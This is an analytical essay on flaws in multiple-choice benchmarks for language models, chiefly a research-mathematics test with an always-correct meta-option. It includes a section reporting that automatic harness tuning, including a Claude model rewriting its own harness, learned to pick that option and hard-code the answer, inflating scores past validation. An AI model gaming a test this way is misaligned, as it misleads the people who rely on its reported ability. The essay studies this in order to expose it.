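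The two studies disagree about MMLU-Pro. After adjusting for the number of options, Raman and colleagues found that nearly all models benefited less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, while the trained model benefited more. Training probably explains this difference. Without it, a model can use only the general habits of test writers, such as making the right answer longer, but a model that has seen thousands of option lists from the same test can also learn that test's habits. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options before training and 41% after.

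An options-only score also doesn't show how a model behaves when it can read the question, because it may then ignore the clues in the options and solve the problem. In research mathematics, the options contain so much of the theorem that a strong model could reconstruct the question and work out the answer mathematically. For example, all five options in the knot item state a lower bound on a number of crossings, so a topologist would hardly need to see the question.

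### What gives an option away

The best-known clue to the right answer is its length. Writers tend to make the right answer longer because it has to be complete and exactly true. One MMLU-Pro question asks which parts of an animal or plant cell are missing from bacteria. The right answer lists six parts, and each of the nine wrong ones lists three.

He and colleagues require false options to be about as long as the correct one, but allow the weakened option to be a little shorter. In the items on knots, the Clifford torus and Fibonacci digits, the weakened option is the shortest. A test-taker who always rules out the shortest option would guess among four options on these items instead of five.

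Small differences in wording or notation can also make an option stand out. Another MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas slowly doubles its volume at constant temperature. Nine options have the unit J/K, and the tenth is "0". The tenth is correct because the gas gains as much entropy as its surroundings lose, but anyone looking for the odd one out would also choose it. In LiveMathematicianBench, the script shuffles the options, so their position is not a clue to the answer.

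A less obvious clue comes from the way in which distractors are made. If a writer alters the key in a different place each time, every distractor shares most of its parts with the key and fewer with the other distractors. The key is then the option that the others are variations of, and one can find it by counting. The knot item is an example:

- A. 2(t − δ) + 1
- B. 2(t − δ + 1) + 1
- C. 2(t − δ)
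- D. 2t − δ + 1
- E. 2(t − δ) + 2

Three of the five options (A, C and E) contain 2(t − δ), and three (A, B and D) end in + 1. Only A, the answer marked correct, has both features. Choosing the option with the most common features therefore leads to the marked answer without any knowledge of knots, even though that answer is false.

The same count works on most of the printed items. In nine of the 13, the key is the theorem itself, and choosing the most common version of each part leads to the key in seven of those nine. It fails on an item from set theory, where three distractors deny something that the key asserts, and gives no clear result on one from algebraic geometry, whose options have too little in common. This is only a rough indication, because someone has to decide what counts as a part and the printed items are not a random sample. A likely reason the count works is the instruction,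 printed for equivalences, that each distractor may differ from the key in only one or two places. This makes the options hard to tell apart mathematically, but it also makes the key easier to find by counting, because each distractor repeats the rest of the key.

### An option designed against shortcuts

He and colleagues describe a different shortcut, option substitution, in which a model tests each option against the question instead of deriving the answer. Testing the unknotted loop in the knot item is an example. They also wanted to stop models from using superficial clues to eliminate options.

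As a remedy, they replaced the theorem in 85 of the 177 items with the sentence "One of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven." They call an option about the other options a *meta-option*. A model should choose it after recognizing that the weakened option can be improved.

Scores on these items were much lower than on the other 92, with or without the proof sketches.

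| Model setting | Theorem among the options (92 items) | Meta-option as key (85 items) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with proof sketch | 79.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort), with proof sketch | 69.6% | 36.5% |

He and colleagues conclude that current models "rely heavily on option substitution" in ordinary multiple-choice tests. They describe GPT-5.4 as more stable than Gemini because its score fell less, and they think the new items test a limited form of mathematical conjecturing.

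The drop is real, but this explanation for it is doubtful. Removing the theorem from the list blocks substitution, but it also prevents a model from recognizing the theorem, whether from memory or from a partial understanding of the subject, and requires it to accept an unusual kind of sentence as an answer. The word "correct" is also ambiguous. In the Mantel item, a solver might prove that n²/3 is a valid bound, disprove the three false options, and choose n²/3 as the strongest true statement available. The script would mark this wrong, although the solver substituted nothing and made no mathematical mistake.

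The results with proof sketches support the same conclusion. A sketch often nearly gives the theorem, and the one for the knot item contains the whole chain of inequalities behind the bound. A model given such a sketch should be able to infer that something stronger than the weakened option holds, yet both models missed about two thirds of the 85 items. They may often have got the mathematics right but avoided the correct option because of its wording.

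The two groups of items also come from different theorems, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the gap. A fairer comparison would give models the same theorem in both forms and count how many wrong answers were the weakened option. If most were, the models had found the true statement and failed only at the last step.

### Automatic tuning finds the pattern

A more serious flaw is that the sentence appears only as the correct answer, so anyone who knows this can answer 85 items without reading them. A reader could guess this pattern from the printed items, because the sentence appears in four of them and is the marked answer each time.

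Software discovered the pattern within months. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied programs that automatically improve a model's *harness*, meaning the prompts, written advice, tools and code around a model whose weights stay fixed. The process runs in a loop:

1. A model answers a set of practice questions using the current harness.
2. A second model (or the same one again) reads the answers and the scores and proposes changes to the harness.
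3. The program tries out the changed versions, and after several rounds it keeps the one with the highest score.

There were 35 questions for practice, 18 for validation and 124 for the final test. The sentence about a stronger result was an option in 21 of the 35 practice questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and it was the right answer every time it appeared.

All three improvement methods tested came to exploit this. Meta-Harness, which rewrites code, added a few lines that search the options for the sentence and return the matching letter before the model sees the question. SkillOpt edits a page of written advice, which came to describe the sentence as the "working default". AHE added a rule about the sentence to the model's instructions.

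To measure how much of each gain came from shortcuts, Ding and colleagues disabled the shortcuts they could detect and reran the practice questions. The last column of the table shows how much of each gain disappeared.

| Method | Model | Gain on practice questions | Share due to shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-Harness | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 77.1 points | 91% |
| Meta-Harness | Qwen3.5-2B | 40.0 points | 64% |
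| Meta-Harness | Qwen3.5-4B | 51.4 points | 78% |
| Meta-Harness | Qwen3-8B | 28.6 points | 100% |
| Meta-Harness | Qwen3.6-35B | 20.0 points | 57% |
| SkillOpt | Qwen3.5-4B | 45.7 points | 88% |
| AHE | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.6 points | 100% |

In the last row, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions and rewrote its own harness. It is by far the strongest model in the table, and all of its gain came from shortcuts.

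Testing on fresh questions usually protects against this kind of overfitting, but here 53 of the 124 fresh questions had the same sentence as an option. The harness that Meta-Harness had built for the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, got all 53 right because its code answered them without using the model. On the other 71 questions, the model got 22 right (31%), somewhat better than the 14 or so expected from random guessing. The total score was 75 out of 124, or 60.5%.

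Two of the tuned harnesses, those for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B, did worse on the test questions than the untuned versions. Always choosing the sentence would have given them at least 53 right answers, or 43%, so they presumably either applied that rule inconsistently or had learned a narrower one from the practice questions.

The benchmark that Ding and colleagues call LiveMath is LiveMathematicianBench, although they cite a different paper, about olympiad problems, as its source. They describe the benchmark as multiple-choice and research-level, they quote the sentence, and their three sets of questions add up to 177.

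### A skill that passes validation

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with another method, Trace2Skill. In this method, a model studies its own successes and failures on practice questions and writes a *skill*, a text of advice that it then receives with every new question. The skill that Qwen3.5-9B wrote for LiveMathematicianBench was 2,603 words long and included a rule about picking the recurring sentence.

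With the skill, the model's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 test questions that include the sentence, but fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. The rule doesn't apply to those 71 questions, so the rest of the long text probably caused the drop. Overall, accuracy rose from about 35% to about 56%, which would look like a large advance in mathematics to anyone who saw only the total.

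To guard against useless skills, Trace2Skill compares each new skill with a short one written by a person and keeps the new one only if it does better on a separate set of questions. On ten such questions from LiveMathematicianBench, the new skill scored 80% and the short one 30%, so Trace2Skill kept the new one. This safeguard failed for the same reason that the fresh test questions failed in the other study.

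Jin and colleagues also gave the skill to stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 points on the questions with the sentence and lost 4.9 on the rest, so its overall score barely changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose from 52.2% to 61.6%. Depending on the model, an average score can therefore hide the shortcut's effect or make it look like general progress.

### The blind baseline

The later counts are consistent with the original paper's 85 items. If 21 practice questions and 53 test questions contain the sentence, the other 11 must be among the 18 validation questions, where Ding and colleagues also report finding it.

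Now take a test-taker who chooses the sentence whenever it is an option and otherwise guesses at random. On average, the number of right answers is

85 + 92 × 1/5 = 103.4,

which is 58.4% of 177. The luck involved in guessing the 92 ordinary items moves this score by only about two points in either direction. Even with every one of those guesses wrong, the score would be 48%.

The average of 58.4% is well above Gemini's 43.5%, the best score in the original paper, and slightly above the 57.1% that Gemini reached with the proof sketches.

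Newer models don't reach the blind baseline either without tuning. On the 124 test questions, where the same rule averages 54.2%, Jin and colleagues report these scores for models without a skill:

| Model | Score on 124 test questions |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% |

All three are also below the 60.5% of the 0.8-billion-parameter model with its few lines of code.

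The true blind baseline is probably higher than 58%, because this calculation treats the 92 ordinary items as free of clues. If counting shared parts led to the correct answer in only half of them, a test-taker using both tricks would get 131 items right, or 74%.

If anything, the sentence lowered the models' scores in the original paper. They had no way to know the pattern, because they saw each item separately and without feedback, and they mostly avoided the sentence. Gemini chose it in only 15 of the 85 items where it was the correct answer. The pattern is a problem for systems that have learned from the test, either because someone tuned them on its questions or because their training data included the questions or a description of how the pipeline makes them. Adding one line about the sentence to Gemini's prompt could in principle raise its score from 43.5% to 83%, if it followed the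 advice and did as well as before on the ordinary items.

New questions alone won't prevent this. LiveMathematicianBench is meant to be renewed every month from recent papers, which protects it against models that have memorized particular theorems. But a rule about the sentence will still work on next month's theorems as long as the pipeline keeps inserting the sentence in the same way.

For now, the best precaution is to report the two groups of items separately, as He and colleagues did. The ordinary items are the better guide to mathematical ability, though an imperfect one. Qwen3.5-9B got 52.7% of the ordinary test questions right without a skill, about the same as GPT-5.4's 52.2% on all 92 ordinary items. The two sets of questions overlap heavily, and the sampling error for the smaller set is about six points. Still, a model with 9 billion parameters would not be expected to match GPT-5.4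 in research mathematics. Clues in the options could partly explain the result, as could the removal of items a frontier model had solved, which may have lowered the scores of similar models more than those of others.

### Repairing the meta-option

The obvious fix is to make the sentence wrong as often as any other option. On a test with five options per item, it should be the correct answer in one fifth of the items that contain it. If it stays in 85 items, it has to be right in 17 and wrong in 68. Always choosing it would then score 20% on those items, the same as random guessing.

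Raman and colleagues added a meta-option, "No other option is correct", to questions with k options. It replaced the right answer in 1/k of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. When the models saw only the options, this brought most scores closer to chance. Reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3.

The balance matters because, without the question, the reasoning models chose the meta-option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning often described the task as a trick question to which "none of the above" would be a typical answer. With the question visible, DeepSeek R1 (70B) erred the other way, choosing the meta-option in only 58% of the cases where it was right but avoiding it in 94% of the cases where it was wrong. A balanced meta-option therefore removes the shortcut, but results still depend to some extent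 on how readily a model rejects all the other options.

LiveMathematicianBench can't use its present sentence as a distractor, because it is almost always true. The distractor would have to name a specific improvement. In the Mantel item, it could be "The bound n²/4 is true, and it remains true with some constant smaller than 1/4". This is false, because two equal groups of points with every possible edge between them reach n²/4 exactly. Such a distractor works only for theorems known to be the best possible, and many new theorems aren't.

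"No other option is true" would be easier to use. When it is the correct answer, all four other options must be false, so the item cannot include a weakened version of the theorem. When it is a distractor, it is false because the theorem is among the options. However, the item would no longer test whether a model can go from a weak true statement to a stronger one, which was the purpose of the original sentence.

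Rewording the sentence for each item, without changing how often it is right, would defeat a program that searches for fixed text, but a model could still learn that any option that refers to the other options is the answer.

A test maker can check for this kind of flaw before publication with very little effort, by listing every option or type of option that occurs in more than one item and counting how often it is the correct answer. This check would have revealed the flaw in LiveMathematicianBench, where one such option or type was correct in all 85 items that contained it.

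## How much do visible options raise scores?

Visible options can raise a model's score even when nothing in their wording gives the answer away, because the model can check each option, which is often easier than finding the answer from scratch. Several studies have given models the same questions with and without options, and the options usually raised scores by more than lucky guesses can explain. None of these studies seems to have used research-level mathematics.

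### Four kinds of help

Suppose a question asks for the sum 1·1! + 2·2! + … + n·n! for every whole number n from 1 upward. (The factorial n! is 1 × 2 × … × n.) The options are:

- A. (n + 1)! − 1
- B. (n + 1)! − n
- C. n·n!
- D. (n + 1)!/2
- E. n² + n − 1

The correct answer is A. To prove it, write each term k·k! as (k + 1)! − k!. When you add the terms, everything cancels except (n + 1)! and −1.

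A solver who misses this trick, or makes a slip in using it, can get help from the options in four ways:

- *Substitution.* For n = 2 the sum is 5, and only A and E give 5. For n = 3 it is 23, and E gives 11, so only A is left.
- *Elimination.* C is just the last term of the sum, so it is too small as soon as there are two terms. E is too small for large n, because the last term alone grows much faster.
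- *Trying again.* Someone who finds the trick but forgets the −1 gets (n + 1)!, which is not on the list. They go back and find the slip. Without options, they would have handed in the wrong formula.
- *The form of the answer.* The options show that a short formula exists, and three of the five contain (n + 1)!. A solver without them can work out 1, 5, 23 and 119, but still has to notice that each is one less than a factorial.

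Models make at least some use of the options. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer responses when they can see options. A model typically first solves the problem as if there were no options. If its answer is not on the list, it tries again or goes through the options one by one.

### Five ways of asking

The experiment in which Raman and colleagues hid the questions was part of the broadest comparison of formats. Their 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, answered questions from 15 benchmarks in five formats:

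- the options without the question
- the question with its options
- the question without options
- the question alone at first, with the options added after the model had reasoned
- a version in which "No other option is correct" took the place of one option

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, so the researchers removed questions with phrases such as "which of the following", leaving 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. The comparison with free response also covers only questions whose answers a program could mark.

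### Knowing, guessing and the excess

Some of the gain from options is plain luck. A model that knows a share A_FT of the answers (its free-response accuracy) and guesses the rest among k options should score

A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = 1/k + A_FT(k − 1)/k.

Raman and colleagues subtract this from the accuracy with options, A_MC, and treat what is left as the excess:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k.

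If a model gets 40% in free response and guesses at random among five options on the remaining questions, its expected multiple-choice score is 40% + 60%/5 = 52%. If it scores 60%, that is 8 percentage points more than guessing would explain.

They call this excess "exploitation", which is too harsh a word for what the formula measures. A solver who honestly rules out two options and guesses among the rest also has a positive excess. So does a model if the marking program rejects its correct free-response answers, because this lowers A_FT without changing A_MC.

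Because A_MC cannot exceed 100%, the excess E is at most (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k. This limit is 48 points for the model in the example, but only 17 points on four-option questions for o3, which got 77.3% without options. Strong models can therefore look less dependent on options because their scores have less room to rise.

### Options before or after the reasoning

Every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored at least 30 points higher when it saw the options before it started to reason. Guessing explains only part of this gain. For a model that scores 50% in free response, guessing among four options adds 12.5 points on average. Nearly every model in the experiment scored higher than it would be expected to by answering the questions it knew and guessing on the rest.

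Raman and colleagues checked the questions that reasoning models got right with options but wrong without them. Working out a wrong number and then picking the closest option explained only about 23% of these cases.

Scores rose substantially when a model could reason with the options in view. If it reasoned before seeing the options and then had to name a letter at once, its score remained a good guide to its free-response ability.

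This control is harder to apply to reasoning models, which start reasoning again when the options appear, but the researchers could switch off the Qwen3 models' reasoning for the second step. After the researchers adjusted for what the options reveal by themselves, all but one of the models compared did better with the options first. The Qwen3 models gained more than any of the ordinary models.

The largest models did not have the largest excesses. Among reasoning models, the three largest excesses came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect, since nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options.

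### Changing the options

Reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they solved each problem first and then saw a list that included "No other option is correct" than when they saw ordinary options from the start. Smaller models tended to lose the most. The added option was right as often as any other, so a solver who works out each answer independently should lose nothing from the change.

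With four options, only a quarter of the questions lose their right answer. If those questions accounted for the whole drop, a 15-point fall would mean the model newly failed 60% of them. But the options also appeared later than before, which may have contributed to the drop.

Harder distractors did not reliably reduce models' advantage over guessing when the question was hidden. Unlike the other models, two Mistral models beat guessing by more on MMLU-Pro, which has harder distractors, than on MMLU.

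Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They took several questions on the same passage or topic, combined their options into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. Five questions with four options each make a list of 20. A model that recognizes the right answer should score just as well on this list, but one that relied on rejecting three weak options now also has to rule out other plausible answers.

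All 18 models lost accuracy. On QuALITY, a reading test, the loss ranged from 3 points for the strongest model to 24 for the weakest. On MMLU-Pro, the strongest lost only 1 point. QuALITY scores recovered fully when the researchers replaced the wrong options with the right answers to unrelated questions, so the length of the option list did not cause the loss.

This experiment mainly measures elimination, which strong models seem to need least, so its result can be consistent with the large gains that Raman and colleagues found for big models. A pooled list still shows the right answer, so a model can still substitute, try again or learn the form of the answer. The models in this experiment also answered directly, with their written reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

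### The mathematics results

Raman and colleagues pool the benchmarks when they compare scores with and without options, so they give no separate gain for GSM8K or MATH. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took the wrong options for both benchmarks from models' own incorrect answers, using 60 open models for GSM8K and five model families for MATH.

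Distractors of this kind should help models less than invented ones. A model that makes a common mistake will often find its wrong answer on the list, so the list won't prompt it to try again. In the factorial problem, a solver who forgot the −1 would probably choose (n + 1)! if it were added as an option.

Options still helped a good deal on MATH. Chandak and colleagues gave its hardest problems to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in both formats. It got about 52% right in free response and significantly more with options. Agreement between the two formats on which problems the model could solve was 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them.

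Park, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *KCSAT-ML*. They gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 203 five-option mathematics problems from the Korean college entrance exam, with and without the options. When GPT-5.1 had to answer without reasoning, it scored about 20% with options and in single digits without them. Given that single-digit score, guessing whenever it didn't know the answer would bring it to between 20% and 27% with options, so the options gave it no benefit beyond lucky guesses. This fits the finding that a model must be able to reason about the options before they help much.

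The exam is too easy to show an effect when models have reasoning switched on. GPT-5.1 solved 93.2% of a larger set of 339 problems without options, so showing the options could raise its score by at most 6.8 points.

The clearest recent numbers come from calculation problems in atmospheric science. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 670 problems with and without four answer options. Without options, a model had to write a program that computed the answer, and the scores below count any result within 20% of the reference answer as correct. The last two columns are calculated with the formula for the excess and rounded to whole points.

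| Model | With options | Without | Knowing or guessing predicts | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 61.9% | 71% | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 55.7% | 67% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 45.8% | 59% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 53.0% | 65% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 29.6% | 47% | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 21.9% | 41% | 16 |

Part of this excess is due to faulty questions. The 670 problems came from 67 templates, and an audit flagged the answers to 19 of the templates. Removing those 19 raised scores by 6 to 18 points without options, but by only 2 to 6 points with them. A model can compute a wrong reference answer only by accident, but it can still pick it from a list. After the removal, the excess was about 9 to 20 points.

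The models' responses partly explain the rest. On problems where a model's program gave an answer that was far off, the model often reached the same wrong number with the options in view and then chose the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not on the list. Having to write a program may also have lowered the scores of the weakest models, though on another set of problems the stronger ones did about equally well with and without code.

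Removing the options can also lower scores sharply on questions that don't involve calculation. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that average accuracy on 2,576 medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reported that reasoning models did substantially better without options on puzzles about what other people believe.

### The missing comparison

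No published study appears to have tested current models on the same research-level mathematics questions with and without options, so the effect of visible options on scores for such questions is unknown.

Visible options could raise scores by a large amount. The formula leaves the most room for this on problems that models rarely solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.5% on LiveMathematicianBench. A model that knows 29% of the answers and guesses the rest would be expected to get that score. So would a model that scores 10% in free response and gains 15.5 points from the options beyond what guessing adds. The published results are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

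LiveMathematicianBench can't provide a fair comparison of scores with and without options, because it excludes the items that a model answered correctly from the stem alone. That model's free-response score on the remaining items is therefore close to zero, and similar models would probably score too low as well. Many of the answers are also bounds or long statements, which are hard to mark without options.

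Questions with short answers would work better, such as the 100 research-level questions with unique answers that 49 mathematicians wrote for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). One could use some models' wrong answers as the wrong options, then give the questions to other models with and without the options. The questions would have to be hard for the models being tested, because options can add little to a score that is already high. GPT-6.1 Sol gets 91.5% on MathArena's final-answer questions from recent papers, so options could add at most 8.5 points there.

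### Do the rankings survive?

Inflated scores would matter less if visible options raised every model's score by about the same amount, because people often use benchmarks to choose between models and need only the ranking to do so.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found some support for this, with a correlation of 0.86 between models' scores on GSM8K with and without options. The correlation fell to 0.71 when the wrong options were random numbers near the right answer, so the choice of wrong options affects how well the two formats agree. But their models named a letter without first writing out any reasoning, so the result doesn't cover the way people now test reasoning models.

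Eltahir and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their two formats on text benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order. Both formats show the options, so these correlations provide little evidence about free response.

Even when the rank correlation is high, the two models a reader wants to compare can change places. In the table above, the rankings with and without options have a correlation of 0.94. Only one pair changes places: DeepSeek-V4-flash leads GPT-5.5 by 8 points with options and trails it by 7 without. Chandak and colleagues found several such changes on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Without options, some open models, including Gemma-3 27B, dropped considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while several of OpenAI's models rose.

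Options can also make weak models look closer to strong ones, as *From Small to Large* reports for medical questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored an average of 11 points higher with options than without them, and the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 21 points higher.

So the ranking is fairly trustworthy for models whose scores are far apart, but much less so for models with close scores, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which are three items apart on LiveMathematicianBench.

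### Is judging claims a skill worth testing?

The other defense is that choosing between similar claims is real mathematical work. Mathematicians decide which of several conjectures is plausible, and referees ask whether a bound could be sharper. The paper by He and colleagues describes part of its test's difficulty as "reasoning among nearby mathematical claims". Even *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), which argues against multiple choice as a standard, accepts that the format tests validation, a useful skill for a model that has to compare or rank answers.

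Some strategies that rely on the options are legitimate. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 180 pieces of written reasoning from models that saw only the options. The models often recalled relevant facts or ruled out false options, which a good test should reward. Trying small cases, as in the factorial problem, is also common practice among mathematicians.

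A mathematician rarely knows in advance that exactly one of five claims is right. To test how much this knowledge raises scores, Chandak and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B each option on the hardest MATH problems separately. To get a problem right, the model had to accept the right option and reject all the others. Its score fell to about 50%, close to its free-response score, so most of its advantage with ordinary options seems to depend on seeing them together and knowing that one must be right.

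Eltahir and colleagues tested the same ability by deleting some of the right answers from their pooled lists and allowing the models to answer "none". On QuALITY, seven of the eight open models still chose an option for 87% to 100% of the questions whose right answer had been deleted. The strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so for 17%. The models answered these reading questions with little or no written reasoning, so models may do better on mathematics when they can write out more reasoning. Still, a high score for choosing the best of five claims is weak evidence that a model would detect when all five are false.

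## When does a multiple-choice score understate what a model can do?

Visible options and lucky guesses raise a model's score, but other features of a test can lower it. The test may leave out what the model does well, its answer key may be wrong, or its software may misread the model's answer.

### Leaving out what models can solve

LiveMathematicianBench removes easy items in two stages. In the stem-only stage, a model reads the stem without the options and writes its own answer. If a second model decides that this answer matches the key, the item is out. Next comes a *hardness filter*, which keeps only items that a chosen model got wrong:

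1. The pipeline writes a second set of distractors for each remaining stem, so every theorem has two versions.
2. A strong model answers all the versions at moderate reasoning effort.
3. If the model misses one version, the test keeps that one. If it misses both, the test keeps the one with the higher quality score.
4. If the model solves both, the theorem drops out of the test.

The final score therefore covers only the items left after filtering. Suppose filtering removes 575 of 1,000 candidate items. A model that gets 45% of the remaining 425 right, and would have got 90% of the removed ones right, has a published score of 45% even though it can answer about 71% of the original pool.

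The stem-only stage removes some of the most interesting successes. He et al. intend it to prevent "rote recall", but most of their theorems are newer than the models' training data. A model that states the conclusion of a month-old theorem from its assumptions has probably worked out or guessed what is true, something He et al. describe as a central difficulty of research.

The hardness filter also puts the model used for filtering at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each solve 60% of 1,000 sound items, and the filter keeps only the 400 that the first model missed. The first model scores zero on these if it repeats its answers. If the second model shares 70% of the first one's mistakes, it solves 120 of the 400 and scores 30%, although the two did equally well on the full set. A model that shared fewer of those mistakes would score higher.

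He and colleagues describe the model they used for filtering only as "a frontier model". None of their eight published scores is near zero (the lowest is 22.0%), so the filter was either a model or setting that isn't among those eight, or one of the eight whose answers vary a lot between runs.

Peng and colleagues name the four models that filtered AlgGeoTest: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. All four also took the test. The filter lowered their scores by keeping only distractors that they had wrongly accepted in at least two of 12 verdicts, but raised them by keeping only true statements that they had mostly accepted. The results don't clearly show the net effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 61.4%, Grok 4, which had no part in the filtering, came second with 59.0%, and o3 came third with 45.6%.

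### Errors survive the filter

A filter that keeps only the items a model gets wrong can't separate hard items from miskeyed ones, because a good model's answer differs from the key on both. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate items are miskeyed, and that the filtering model matches the key on 60% of the sound items and 10% of the miskeyed ones. The filter then keeps 380 of the 950 sound items and 45 of the 50 miskeyed ones, which raises the share of miskeyed items from 5% to nearly 11%.

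The problem grows as the filtering model improves. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Filtering model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Miskeyed items kept | Share miskeyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 60% | 380 | 45 | 11% |
| 80% | 190 | 45 | 19% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 98% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

With a nearly perfect filtering model, most of the "hardest" items would simply be wrong.

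Having two versions of each theorem changes the figures somewhat. If the fault is in one set of distractors, the share of errors is still about 11% in the 60% case. If the theorem itself is false, both versions are faulty, and the share is about 7.5%, because sound theorems now have two chances to stay in. (This treats the model's answers to the two versions as independent.)

The stem-only stage doesn't catch these errors either. If the answer key is wrong and a model writes the correct answer, its answer doesn't match the key and the item stays.

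Filtering may also have increased the share of items whose key is the sentence about a stronger result, since models tend to avoid that sentence. If the stem-only stage compares answers with the printed key, it can't remove any of these items, because a model that hasn't seen the options wouldn't answer "One of the remaining options is correct".

### When the better solver loses

A model that notices the wrong answer key for the knot question and answers C gets no credit, while a model that guesses at random has a one-in-five chance of getting the point.

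Miskeyed items can reverse a ranking. If model X solves 80% of the 380 sound items above and answers all 45 miskeyed items correctly, it scores 304 points, because its correct answers to the miskeyed items are marked wrong. If model Y solves only 75% of the sound items but chooses the wrong answer in the key on 20 of the miskeyed ones, it scores 285 + 20 = 305 points and ranks above X.

Wrong answer keys also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. A perfect mathematician would be marked right on 380 of the 425 items, or 89%. (The limit is a little higher if some faulty items have two right options and the key is one of them.) A model that scores 95% must have matched at least 24 wrong keys, by luck, by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, or by already knowing the keyed answers.

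Land and Bikel found one model that may have learned a test's errors. The test's labels recorded which of several chatbot responses was best, including responses to mathematics problems. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to rate other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that test data had leaked into its training or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. They saw no such pattern on the multiple-choice tests, which include MATH and GSM8K.

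The highest achievable score is hard to determine on a test that nobody has mastered, because an item that every model misses may be too hard or may have the wrong answer marked as correct.

### Trouble with "none of the above"

Models often fail to say that the right answer is missing, even when they can pick it out if it is there. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on three versions of MMLU questions. Average accuracy was 73.8% with the original options, 67.4% when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right answer. People have this trouble too, and in an older experiment that the paper cites, students' average fell from 61.4% to 41.8%.

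The loss was smaller in mathematics, at 18% for college questions and 20% for high-school ones, than in business ethics, at 66%. Tam and colleagues suggest that a solver who has calculated an answer can easily see that it isn't on the list. This helps less with research theorems, where the question is often which of several statements is strongest and there may be no calculated value to look for.

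Some of the loss comes from the questions themselves. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. When "a fetus" is removed from the options, "an embryo" is a tempting and arguably fair answer. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, but its decisions matched people's on only 72.4% of a sample of 200.

Habit seems to explain part of the rest. In *None of the Others* (2025), Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on MMLU, well below what random guessing would score, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Reasoning models fell much less, o3-mini from 89% to 65% and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 72% to 60%.

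Training can partly replace this habit with the opposite bias. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on such questions, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong.

Newer models still have the problem, though to very different degrees. Eltahir and colleagues added a "none of these" option to reading questions and removed the right answer from some of them. Where the right answer was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the worst of the 11 models did so 56% of the time. Gemini also chose "none" for 18% of the questions that still had their right answer. As in the pooled tests, the models wrote little or no reasoning.

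How often models choose "none of the above" when it is the only right option depends heavily on the distractors. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that several models did so 93% to 100% of the time with random distractors, 79% to 88% with the original distractors of HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and only 7% to 37% with lists based on European Court of Human Rights cases. Distractors in research mathematics are close variants of a real theorem, so they should be more like HotpotQA's than the random ones, but nobody seems to have measured the effect for them.

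An option such as "something else" can also overstate what a model can do. A model that makes an error may get a value that isn't listed, choose "something else", and be marked correct because the true value isn't listed either. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found this in about 11% of the GPT-4o outputs that contained an error.

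### Right answers that the software misses

A model can also lose points after finding the right option if the marking script fails to extract the letter of its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) examines inconsistent marking.

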